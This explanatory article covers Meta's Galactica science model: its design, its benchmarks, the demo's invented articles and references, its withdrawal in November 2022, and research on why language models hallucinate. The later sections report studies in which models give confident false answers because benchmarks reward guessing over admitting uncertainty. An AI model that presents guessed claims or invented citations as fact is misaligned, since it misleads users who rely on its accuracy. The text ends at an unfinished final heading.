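# Meta's Galactica: the science language model withdrawn in November 2022 and the dispute over its fabrications

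## What was Galactica, and what did Meta say it could do?

Galactica was a language model for science. Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, released it with a public demo on 15 November 2022. Scientists who tried the demo found that it produced false articles and references to nonexistent papers, all in a confident scholarly style. Meta took the demo down on 17 November but left the model free to download.

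A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, often a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares the training to a "fill-the-blank word-guessing game". What the network learns is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's website.

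A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It can continue a text, but it has not been trained to follow instructions, decline requests or admit ignorance. Developers usually add these abilities later through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Galactica never went through that stage. Like every language model of its time, it was also liable to hallucinate, which means producing fluent text that states something false, or cites something that does not exist, with no sign of doubt.

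### An alternative to the search engine

The people who built Galactica came to research through Papers with Code, a website that helped readers of machine learning papers find the matching code. Ross Taylor, who had worked in sports betting and finance, and Robert Stojnic, one of the original developers of Wikipedia, started the site in 2018, and Meta bought it in 2019. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, who led the Galactica project, told the researcher Nathan Lambert that a team of seven or eight built the model when language models were not a priority at Meta. He guessed that OpenAI had about 200 people working on the same kind of problem.

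*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the model's release, was about information overload. It traced the complaint to the engineer Vannevar Bush, who wrote in 1945 that the volume of publications had grown beyond anyone's ability to use it. By May 2022, researchers were submitting an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. The team argued that search engines give only limited help because they send readers to sources such as Wikipedia or the protein database UniProt, where people have to write and update every entry by hand.

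Taylor and colleagues proposed using a model's weights for much of this work. A network trained on the literature could, in principle, write a review article or encyclopedia entry on demand, and might find connections between papers that no single person had read together. They called this the next interface between people and scientific knowledge, and contrasted it with the "store-and-retrieve" approach of the previous half-century. They acknowledged that weights are less reliable than a database, because a model may blend separate facts, but said that weights also let it associate facts that a database keeps apart. The team saw a "strong case" for using retrieval in future work, where documents are looked up and given to the model, but first wanted to find out how well a model could do with its weights alone.

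### How the team built it

Galactica came in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The team capped the largest so that it would fit on a single server with Nvidia's A100 chips, within reach of at least some university laboratories. Every size could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time. The arXiv papers in the training data averaged roughly 17,500 tokens, so the model could not process a typical paper all at once.

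Galactica was unusual in its training data. Taylor and colleagues deliberately chose the sources for a collection of 106 billion tokens, much smaller than the huge, mostly unfiltered collections of web text that developers of general models were using. Half of the text behind Google's PaLM, for instance, was social media conversation. Papers made up 83% of Galactica's collection. Most of the rest was computer code and reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks, with small shares for scientific databases and heavily filtered web pages. The team left out papers from journals with a low impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

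Meta's figure of 48 million papers includes about 40 million that were represented in the training data only by their abstracts, because the full texts were not open access, according to the paper's appendix. The remaining papers, roughly 8 million, were included in full and supplied about nine-tenths of the tokens from papers.

The team trained the model on the whole collection about 4.25 times, for a total of 450 billion tokens. Earlier research had suggested that repeating training text harms a model, which may start to memorise that text and get worse at handling new text. The team saw no such damage in the first four passes, and stopped training when the largest model showed the first signs of it at the start of the fifth.

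They also added special tokens to mark off kinds of content that ordinary prose models handle badly:

- Citations stood between an opening and a closing marker, with the title of the cited paper and its first author's surname in between. A user could type a sentence, end it with the opening marker, and have the model fill in a reference. On the team's tests the largest model named the right paper in 37% to 69% of cases.
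- Step-by-step working had its own marker, meant to serve as scratch paper. Inside it the model could write out a calculation line by line, or write a short program for arithmetic it could not do reliably. The team did not switch on the running of those programs in its experiments.
- Molecules appeared in SMILES, a notation that spells out a chemical structure as a line of characters, and proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. The team used only 2 million of the 110 million compounds in the database PubChem, so that chemical strings would not crowd out ordinary language.

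Galactica also differs slightly from other base models because the team mixed about 1.3 million prompts into its training text. The prompts came from existing machine learning datasets, and many were questions with their answers. They made up only 0.3% of the tokens. The team included them so that the model could handle common tasks straight away, and they affect how its scores should be interpreted.

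### What the tests measured

Meta led with a test of how well Galactica could recall equations. The team gave the model the name of a well-known formula, such as Bessel's differential equation, and had it write the formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics and physics. Galactica scored 68.2% on 434 equations, marked by hand. The latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 49.0%, and OPT, Meta's own general model, scored 8.9%. Galactica's score ranged from 83.5% in mathematics to 36.4% in economics. This was a test of memory, as Taylor and colleagues said, and it used popular equations that a scientific collection repeats many times. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model had absorbed the standard formulas, but much weaker evidence about anything obscure.

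Galactica solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a reasoning test made up of competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. PaLM solved 8.8%, although it had more than four times as many parameters. The paper's abstract gives those two scores, and the full results also include 33.6% for Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. Galactica scored 20.4% when it was shown five worked examples before each problem, but 16.6% with the team's own scratch-paper marker. On the mathematical parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the marker raised Galactica's score from 35.8% to 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for Chinchilla, a model from Google's DeepMind.

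Galactica's main medical result was on PubMedQA, a test in which a model answers research questions with yes, no or maybe, using the abstract of a biomedical paper. It scored 77.6%, above the previous record of 72.2%. However, the team had included PubMedQA's training set as prompts in Galactica's own training. They did the same with MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and both parts of ARC, a school science test. The paper labels all of these "in-domain". The model that held the old PubMedQA record had also trained for the task, so that comparison seems reasonably fair. Galactica's lead over general models without such training, such as its 52.9% against OPT's 29.6% on MedMCQA, means less. Taylor and colleagues conceded that they had not separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scientific text.

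Still, training on similar questions cannot explain all of Galactica's results. The team left the training set for MedQA, a test built from US medical licensing exam questions, out of Galactica's training data. Galactica scored 44.4% on the test, almost matching the 44.6% of the best specially trained model. It also beat OPT by 48.7% to 43.4% on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks, which surprised the team.

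Later models overtook all of these scores long ago. In the interview with Lambert, Taylor described MATH as almost solved and Galactica as "a bronze age model". He also said that on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Galactica gave the right answer about 48% of the time on a single attempt. When it had a hundred attempts at each problem, it got 98% of them right at least once. Galactica mostly had the ability to solve these problems, but a user who asked once could not count on a correct answer.

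### The paper's cautions and the launch pitch

Taylor and colleagues wrote that users need assurance that a model's output is correct, and that developing such a layer of verification "is critical for production applications". They recommended adding retrieval for fine-grained facts. They thought the citation feature, which still leaned towards popular papers, would probably need more work before anyone built it into a product. The developers went further in the model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, a short technical sheet that Meta publishes alongside the weights. They named researchers who study language models as the main intended users, and warned that Galactica was "often prone to hallucination", especially on less cited concepts, and that training on good academic text did not prevent this.

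In the demo, Meta presented the model as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know ..." and suggested asking it for literature reviews, wiki articles or lecture notes, according to an Ars Technica report that CCStartup reposted. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* said people could request a wiki entry or a research paper on nearly any subject. A "Generate More" button extended the text each time the user pressed it, and Social Media Today noted in launch week that users could build an entire paper this way, including references and formulas.

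Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, made the boldest claim. On launch day he wrote on Twitter that users could type in a text and Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The blog entry *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) quotes the post from MIT Technology Review. Social Media Today reported a more modest description from LeCun, who said the tool was to writing papers what driving assistance is to driving, and "won't write papers automatically for you". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Someone who had read only the launch-day post would have expected a finished paper with trustworthy references.

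Meta warned users that Galactica's output could be wrong. The demo displayed the line "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text" under every text, as AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reported. Another notice, which The News' *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quotes, told users in capital letters never to follow a language model's advice without verification. A third warned that the text might look authentic and confident but be "subtly wrong in important ways", especially on highly technical subjects, which were what the model was for.

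Members of Meta's staff gave different accounts of whether Galactica was meant for writing papers. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that it was "absolutely a research project" and that using it to write papers was not the intent. Yet Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement to supply a "co-pilot for writing papers" to Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor that many scientists use. Scientists could have prompted it for citations as they wrote. The team had already used Galactica to suggest missing citations for its own paper and to help write the abstract and conclusion. Pineau may have been speaking only of the demo, but the team clearly planned a tool for drafting papers.

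Taylor's team also released the demo to see what scientists would type into such a system, partly because those queries would be useful for instruction tuning and partly to catch up with larger rivals. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor said they had shared the model "warts and all" in good faith, trusting four disclaimers about hallucination to set expectations. He wrote that the team was overstretched and had released a "demo of a base model without checks".

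## What did the demo get wrong, and why was it withdrawn?

Meta put the demo online on Tuesday 15 November 2022, and users were posting its mistakes the same day. By Wednesday scientists were joking about it. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces a post in which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell wrote that her job still felt secure. The demo was still working on the morning of Thursday 17 November, when mathematicians who use Lean, a program for checking proofs, pasted new output from it into their public chat. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, also posted a thread about his own failed tests that day. Meta took the demo down on Thursday too, "early Thursday morning" according to Vice, presumably US time. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that the demo had stopped working before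 Meta commented, and added the company's response on 18 November.

Some reports, such as Andrew Ng's *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, say the demo lasted two days, counting the time between November 15 and 17, while others, such as Fortune (2023), say three, counting every date it was up.

### Ernest Davis's two queries

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, kept one of the most careful records of the demo's first day. *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) presents two requests with the model's answers and lists what was right and wrong in each. Both requests began with "wiki article on", one of the uses Meta's page suggested.

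The first prompt was for an article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, the number in Newton's law that sets how strongly two masses attract each other. The classic measurement is Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment of 1798. Galactica instead wrote about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested Einstein's general theory of relativity. The satellite carried gyroscopes to detect two small effects, the curving of space-time by the Earth's mass and the dragging of space-time by the Earth's rotation.

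Davis credited the article with several correct facts: Gravity Probe B tested those two effects, Leonard Schiff proposed it, Francis Everitt led it, and Gravity Probe A was an earlier test of Einstein's theory. But much of the surrounding history was false.

| Subject | Galactica's article | Davis's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff's education | A graduate student at Princeton in 1960, with a doctorate in 1962 | A doctorate from MIT in 1937 |
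| Schiff's career | A professor at the University of Maryland | Posts at Pennsylvania and Stanford, never Maryland |
| Everitt's education | Schiff's student, with a doctorate in 1967 | A doctorate from Imperial College in 1959 |
| Gravity Probe A | A gyroscope mission that NASA cancelled in 1966 over budget cuts | A 1976 launch that used masers (devices that can serve as very precise clocks) and no gyroscopes |

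The article also included a warning not to confuse "GP-B" with Gravity Probe B, though they are the same experiment. Anyone who looked up the people it named would have found real physicists who had worked on the experiment, and might well have trusted the rest.

Davis's second request was for an article on the transit of Venus, when the planet passes between the Earth and the Sun. Galactica defined it correctly. Transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. The latest pair fell in 2004 and 2012, and the previous pair in 1874 and 1882. Galactica listed more than forty dates, including runs of consecutive years such as 1557 to 1562. Two of them, 1631 and 1639, were real transits. After those, the list went backwards almost year by year until the text broke off in the 1540s.

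In the article, the Greek astronomer Aristarchus used a transit in 362 BC, about half a century before he was born. Aristarchus did estimate the distance to the Sun, as Davis noted, but by another method, and astronomers did not use a transit for that purpose until 1761. Galactica also gave 1882 as the last known transit, just above a caption reading "Transit of Venus 2004". A reader who knew no astronomy could have caught that contradiction, but the false doctorates in the first article were harder to spot because nothing else on the page conflicted with them.

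### Bears, crushed glass and invented papers

Lean users tested Galactica on their own subject. Johan Commelin asked for an article on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project in which mathematicians used Lean to check a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's. Galactica instead described a 2007 video game about an alien named Rex. The game supposedly used Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft did not sell until 2010.

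Commelin also asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Galactica instead wrote that if an odd prime *p* divides *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* − *cᵖ*, then *p* divides *a*, *b* or *c*. This is false. When *p* = 3, *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the expression equals −6, which is a multiple of 3, but none of *a*, *b* and *c* is.

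Galactica generated a biography of Denny Vrandečić, a founder of Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, that got basic facts wrong. He reproduced it in *Galactica article about Denny Vrandečić*. According to the biography, he was born in 1968, took degrees in Massachusetts, taught at Stanford for ten years and created Freebase, a different database. It correctly credited him for Wikidata, but he was born in 1978 and took his doctorate in Karlsruhe.

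Some users tested whether Galactica would write nonsense on request. MIT Technology Review reported that it wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) described an entry about a fictional paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, by JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, reported that the user who got that entry generated several such papers. One recommended crushed glass as "a source of dietary silicon", supposedly good for bones. Another reviewed nonexistent studies in which pigs that ate glass gained more weight and died less often.

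Black's requests were more like a working scientist's. He asked how to build a realistic 3D figure of a clothed person from a single image or video, a problem in his own field. AI Business reported that Galactica responded with a paper and a code repository that did not exist, and credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It also produced an abstract for a paper that it falsely credited to Thiemo Alldieck of Google. These fabricated references were particularly hard to spot because a specialist would expect to see those researchers' names.

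The demo's filter also blocked legitimate topics. Vice reported that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Users who hit the filter got a message asking them to try again and to remember that this was a scientific language model. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, the filter also blocked naked mole rats but allowed a request for instructions for making a fertiliser bomb. JPxG and colleagues also mention articles on the "benefits of antisemitism".

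Taylor later confirmed to Lambert that the team had used a block list. He said such lists block words that are harmless in context, and that this can offend people too. This was a serious drawback in a tool meant to cover the scientific literature, because researchers who study racism or AIDS can hardly avoid those words.

### How much the examples prove

These outputs show that Galactica could write an entirely false article in the same style as a true one, and that it did so for ordinary requests as well as for jokes. They don't show how often this happened, because people share output that is funny or alarming and few post a competent summary. One early user reported that Galactica had not been fooled by a question and had given a decent answer. Ars Technica also noted that some people found the demo promising and useful.

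Specialists who tested Galactica on their own subjects offer somewhat better evidence. Black wrote that the answers were wrong or biased "in all cases" that he tried. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged 85% of the information in Galactica's article about him to be wrong, according to The Decoder. Two researchers who wrote about the model for The Conversation found that it used the right buzzwords from their fields but mixed up the details of related algorithms. But each of them made only a few requests, and people tend to test a model on topics they know unusually well. Those topics are often obscure, and the developers had warned in the model card that Galactica hallucinated more on such topics. Davis's example, the transit of Venus, is an exception, since any encyclopedia covers it.

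The demo was withdrawn before anyone measured its error rate, which would have required marking its answers to a fixed list of typical questions. JPxG and colleagues generated an article about The Signpost that gave it a fictitious past as a printed paper, but they did not save the article because they did not expect the site to close so soon. Meta's Joelle Pineau later told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. That may be true, but VentureBeat's article gives no figures to support it.

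### The withdrawal and the explanations

Papers with Code announced the withdrawal on Twitter on 17 November. The team thanked people for trying the demo and giving feedback. It said it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models were available to researchers who wanted to learn more or reproduce the paper's results. The team gave no reason for the pause. When Vice and MIT Technology Review asked Meta for comment, the company referred both to this statement. LeCun separately posted a complaint that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing" the demo.

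The pause became permanent. *Who killed Galactica* (2024) noted nearly two years later that there was still no version that people could use directly, although the weights remained online.

*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took the statement to mean that researchers would have to ask for the models, but they did not have to. On 19 November a Lean user posted a link to the project's public GitHub page. After the demo had closed, the blog AI Weirdness tried one of the smaller versions on another public site and got the answer that 28 giraffes had flown on lunar missions. A more sensible question, about the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser, produced an answer about a billion times too high.

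*Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* questioned what it meant to pause a demo while the models remained available. The pause changed who could easily use Galactica, because anyone with a browser could use the demo, whereas running the largest model took a server and the skill to set it up.

A year later Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta took the demo down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She thought the release had been low-key, but the public came to expect a product, and the gap between that expectation and the state of the research was too big. She conceded that Meta had "probably misjudged" this. In *Who killed Galactica*, Black called the closure "a good decision" because it made clear that Galactica was a research prototype.

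Also in November 2023, Taylor put more of the blame on the team for releasing a base model "without checks", and said they had known what critics were likely to say. His explanation of why the launch went badly is compatible with Pineau's account, but he did not say who decided to withdraw the demo.

He said more in August 2024, when he told Lambert that the team had known people might not be ready for such a demo, "especially with the Meta branding", and had probably taken more risk than it should have. He thought the criticism was overblown, but said it "reached a critical point where things didn't work out". He also said that there was more to the story of how the demo came down, that he was not sure he could talk about it, and that the true reasons would astonish people.

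Taylor was in a position to know, so his remark gives some reason to doubt that Pineau's explanation is complete. But he gave no details, and nothing in her account or Meta's statement points to a hidden reason. It is also not publicly known who decided to withdraw the model. Ng praised the authors for withdrawing it so quickly, which assumes that the choice was theirs, but Taylor's account leaves open the possibility that someone above them ordered it. *Who killed Galactica* credits Black's criticism with forcing Meta to act. His thread was prominent, but he posted it on the day of the withdrawal, after two days of complaints from other people, so it was at most the final factor in the decision.

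### What Meta changed for Llama

Meta told Fortune in January 2023 that the release had produced feedback that would improve later models. The first visible change was that researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights of its next model, Llama, a general-purpose language model released on 24 February 2023. According to VentureBeat, when someone asked LeCun why, he said that Meta had made Galactica available to everyone, and people "threw vitriol at our face" and told the company it would destroy the fabric of society.

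He presented the form as a response to hostile critics. Pineau described the lessons in more practical terms, saying that if she were doing it again, Meta would "manage the release". She also said that Galactica had come without a responsible-use guide, which tells developers what a model is suited for and what to check before they build on it, and that Meta had since learned to provide one. Llama 2, released in July 2023, included such a guide.

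About a week after Meta released the first Llama, someone posted a download link for its weights on the message board 4chan, and from then on people could get them without applying to Meta.

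## Why did a model trained on scientific papers make things up?

Galactica's training measured how well the model predicted text, without checking whether the text was true. At each position in a document, the model estimated how likely each token in its vocabulary was to come next. The training procedure then adjusted the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable.

For well-known material, the most likely text is usually correct. Papers and textbooks print Bessel's equation many times in much the same form, so a model that continues the pattern gets it right. A minor physicist's biography is harder. Thousands of articles say that someone received a doctorate from a certain university in a certain year, so the model learns to write that kind of sentence. But its training data may give the physicist's own university only once, or never, and the model is then likely to fill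 in a plausible university and year. That is presumably why Galactica wrote in Davis's test that Leonard Schiff received his doctorate in 1962.

A base model also has no separate step for deciding whether a request makes sense. It treats the request as the top of a page and writes what would probably come next. Taylor and colleagues had converted their whole collection to Markdown, a simple notation for headings and other formatting. Lambert recalled that Galactica failed when a user just asked for a poem about a sad goldfish, but did well when the user wrote the request as a heading. The most likely text under a heading is an article on that subject. Very few documents in a scientific collection begin with a title and then explain that its subject does not exist, so when a user asked for the history of bears in space, Galactica wrote one.

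### How Galactica wrote a reference

Taylor and colleagues tried storing citations in the training text as either the cited paper's title or an alphanumeric code. They found that with titles, the model predicted citations more accurately, but smaller models were also more prone to hallucinate them. The words in a title are related to the sentence that cites it, which helps the model find the right one, whereas it has to memorise a code outright. But a model can also combine words that suit the sentence into a title that doesn't exist.

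Meta's researchers tested the finished model in three ways and compared it with conventional search methods: a keyword search and two versions of a neural network that matches a passage to papers with a similar meaning.

| What the model had to cite | Number of cases | Largest Galactica model | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper that introduced a machine learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
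| The paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| The paper that the authors of a real arXiv article cited at that point | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica beat search on every test. It got 63.4% of answers wrong on the hardest one, but those answers were not necessarily fabrications. A wrong answer could be a real paper, and even a sensible choice, since several papers may support the same sentence and the test accepted only the one originally cited. Taylor told Lambert that when the model didn't know what to cite, it would sometimes cite a general review. But Galactica could also name a paper that did not exist, whereas a search method can return only papers in its index, so its mistakes are always real papers.

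Taylor blamed the temperature setting for much of the demo's trouble with references. He told Lambert that citation had worked "really well", but that the team raised the temperature to 0.7 because the prose came out better, which made citations less accurate and left the model with a tendency to "hallucitate".

Suppose that at some point in a title the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the first. At a temperature *T* above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and picks at random in those proportions. With *T* = 0.7, the four probabilities become about 0.73, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.06, so the software picks a less likely token about one time in four. If a title has four such points, the software picks the most likely token at all of them less than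 a third of the time. A different first word may lead to the title of another real paper, but a different word halfway through can easily produce a title that does not exist.

Taylor's explanation is plausible, but he gave no figures, and it can only be part of the answer. At a temperature of zero, the model would still write the most likely title, whether or not such a paper existed. The software could also have avoided the problem he described by using a temperature of zero inside references and 0.7 elsewhere, since a special token marked the start of every reference.

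### Did cleaner data help?

A common explanation for hallucination is that models repeat errors in their training data. Galactica's carefully chosen training data made it a good test of this. Taylor and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The largest Galactica model chose the right answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, another large general model. Galactica's three smallest versions also scored 19%, although they had trained on the same data as the largest.

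The team concluded that "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task". That seems right, but the test provides little evidence about invented references, because it is multiple-choice and asks mostly about popular misconceptions.

The paper's tests of factual recall give some support to Joelle Pineau's claim to VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. Galactica completed 43.1% of chemical reactions correctly, against 35.1% for GPT-3, and put 29.4% of minerals in the right group, against 18.3%. But on a set of biomedical facts it scored 8.0%, slightly below GPT-3's 8.4% and BLOOM's 9.7%. The team suspected that its wording of those questions made them hard for every model.

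Pineau may well be right about standard technical facts, but the recall tests don't settle whether she is right about references, which were a large part of the complaints. Galactica also wrote in formats full of names, dates and citations, so it could have made fewer errors per claim than a general model and still made more per page.

### Is hallucination built in?

Yann LeCun, who had defended Galactica, later argued that all models of this kind have a basic flaw. In talks from 2023 onwards, he assumed that each new token has some probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, and that these errors are independent. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a 100-token answer and below 1% for a 500-token answer.

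The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the poor assumptions that errors are evenly spread and independent. Most tokens in a sentence are nearly certain given the earlier ones, so the risk is concentrated in a few, such as a surname or a year. Errors also depend on earlier errors because a model continues from its own mistakes, as Galactica probably did when it listed transits of Venus for one year after another.

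A model can also recover from an error, or avoid one by writing more. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one, although LeCun's formula predicts that the longer answer should be less reliable.

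In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun described one form of correction to the Google executive James Manyika: a language model produces many candidate answers, and a second network picks the best. He does not count such systems as "pure" language models, so his argument fits Galactica, which wrote each text straight through, better than it fits many current systems. He also expects errors because developers can train a model on good answers to common questions but will never cover all the unusual ones.

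Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, reached a related conclusion about rare facts with a more careful argument. They thought writing one token at a time mattered no more than people speaking one word at a time. They argued that the errors arise because a model learns from a limited sample of text, and would arise even if every sentence in that sample were true.

Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors chosen at random, and use the model to sort them by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

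error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies at that threshold. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. In the case of birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. If nothing in the data hints at someone's birthday, the model sorts no better than a coin toss, with an error rate of 0.5. The formula then puts its error rate when writing close to 1.

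In a simplified setting, they also estimated how often this should happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all. Spelling and grammar are different because they follow patterns, so a model can get them right in sentences it has never seen.

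When a model writes a reference, the patterns it has learned can supply a likely title for a paper on the subject, but they can't establish whether that paper exists or who wrote it. This fits the warning in Galactica's model card that the model hallucinated more on less cited concepts.

The proof does not show that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that language models can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

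### Why later training has not removed it

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests give developers a reason not to train it that way. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with only a 10% chance of being right will still score more on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

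| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before guessing pays | Average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including one that used the hardest problems from MATH. They proposed stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model could adjust to it.

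In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and told the models how they would score the answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

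The same article gives an example of how the usual scoring can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but it does not show how much of any model's hallucination comes from that reward. It also cannot explain the behaviour of Galactica, a base model, though it helps explain why newer models with a lot of later training still invent things.

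### How often newer models invent references

The first widely used figures on fabricated references came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's in that study were fabricated. The rate has still not fallen close to zero in models working without search.

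In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of responses were fabricated references, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the list of authors was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the co-authors were invented.

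These figures are probably higher than a user would see in ordinary work. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was already fabricated in the published article, so there may have been no obvious real paper to find. Walters and Wilder let the models choose what to cite, which makes it easier to stick to famous papers. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether models have become better or worse since GPT-4.

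Topaz and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%. But it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%. Declining so often reduced the number of false references from Opus 4.8, but the references it did give were no more trustworthy than Sonnet's.

Training models to use search may even lead them to fabricate more references when search is unavailable. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 on research-level mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited far more works and produced more fake references per response. The suggested reason is that developers had rewarded them for supporting claims with sources they had looked up, and the models kept citing in the same way when they could not search. This is a conjecture,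 but the same shift appeared in models from three companies.

Retrieval works much better when a system takes its references from the documents it finds. OpenScholar, a literature-review system, searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages and writes its answer from them. This is close to the design that Galactica's team had left for future work. *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that models without retrieval often struggled to give correct citations. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, such models fabricated 78% to 98% of titles when asked for recent literature, while the researchers found no fabricated references in OpenScholar's computer science and biomedical reviews. A real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it, and the researchers cautioned, according to Nature Asia (2026), that these systems cannot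 fully automate literature reviews.

Simply giving a model web access is less dependable. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% to 94.93%, and that online search had no consistent effect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten models and agents, most of them with search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 13.3% for Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, and 3.5% for OpenAI's. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's agent might be citing only pages it had opened.

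Many of these errors are easy to catch. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

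Meta could have added a similar check to the Galactica demo, looking up each cited title and removing any that had no match. The citation markers made the titles easy to find, and the team had already built a searchable index of references for its comparison with keyword search. The check would have caught many of the invented papers, but not the errors about Schiff's doctorate or the transits of Venus.

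## Was Galactica dangerous, or was LeCun right to defend it?

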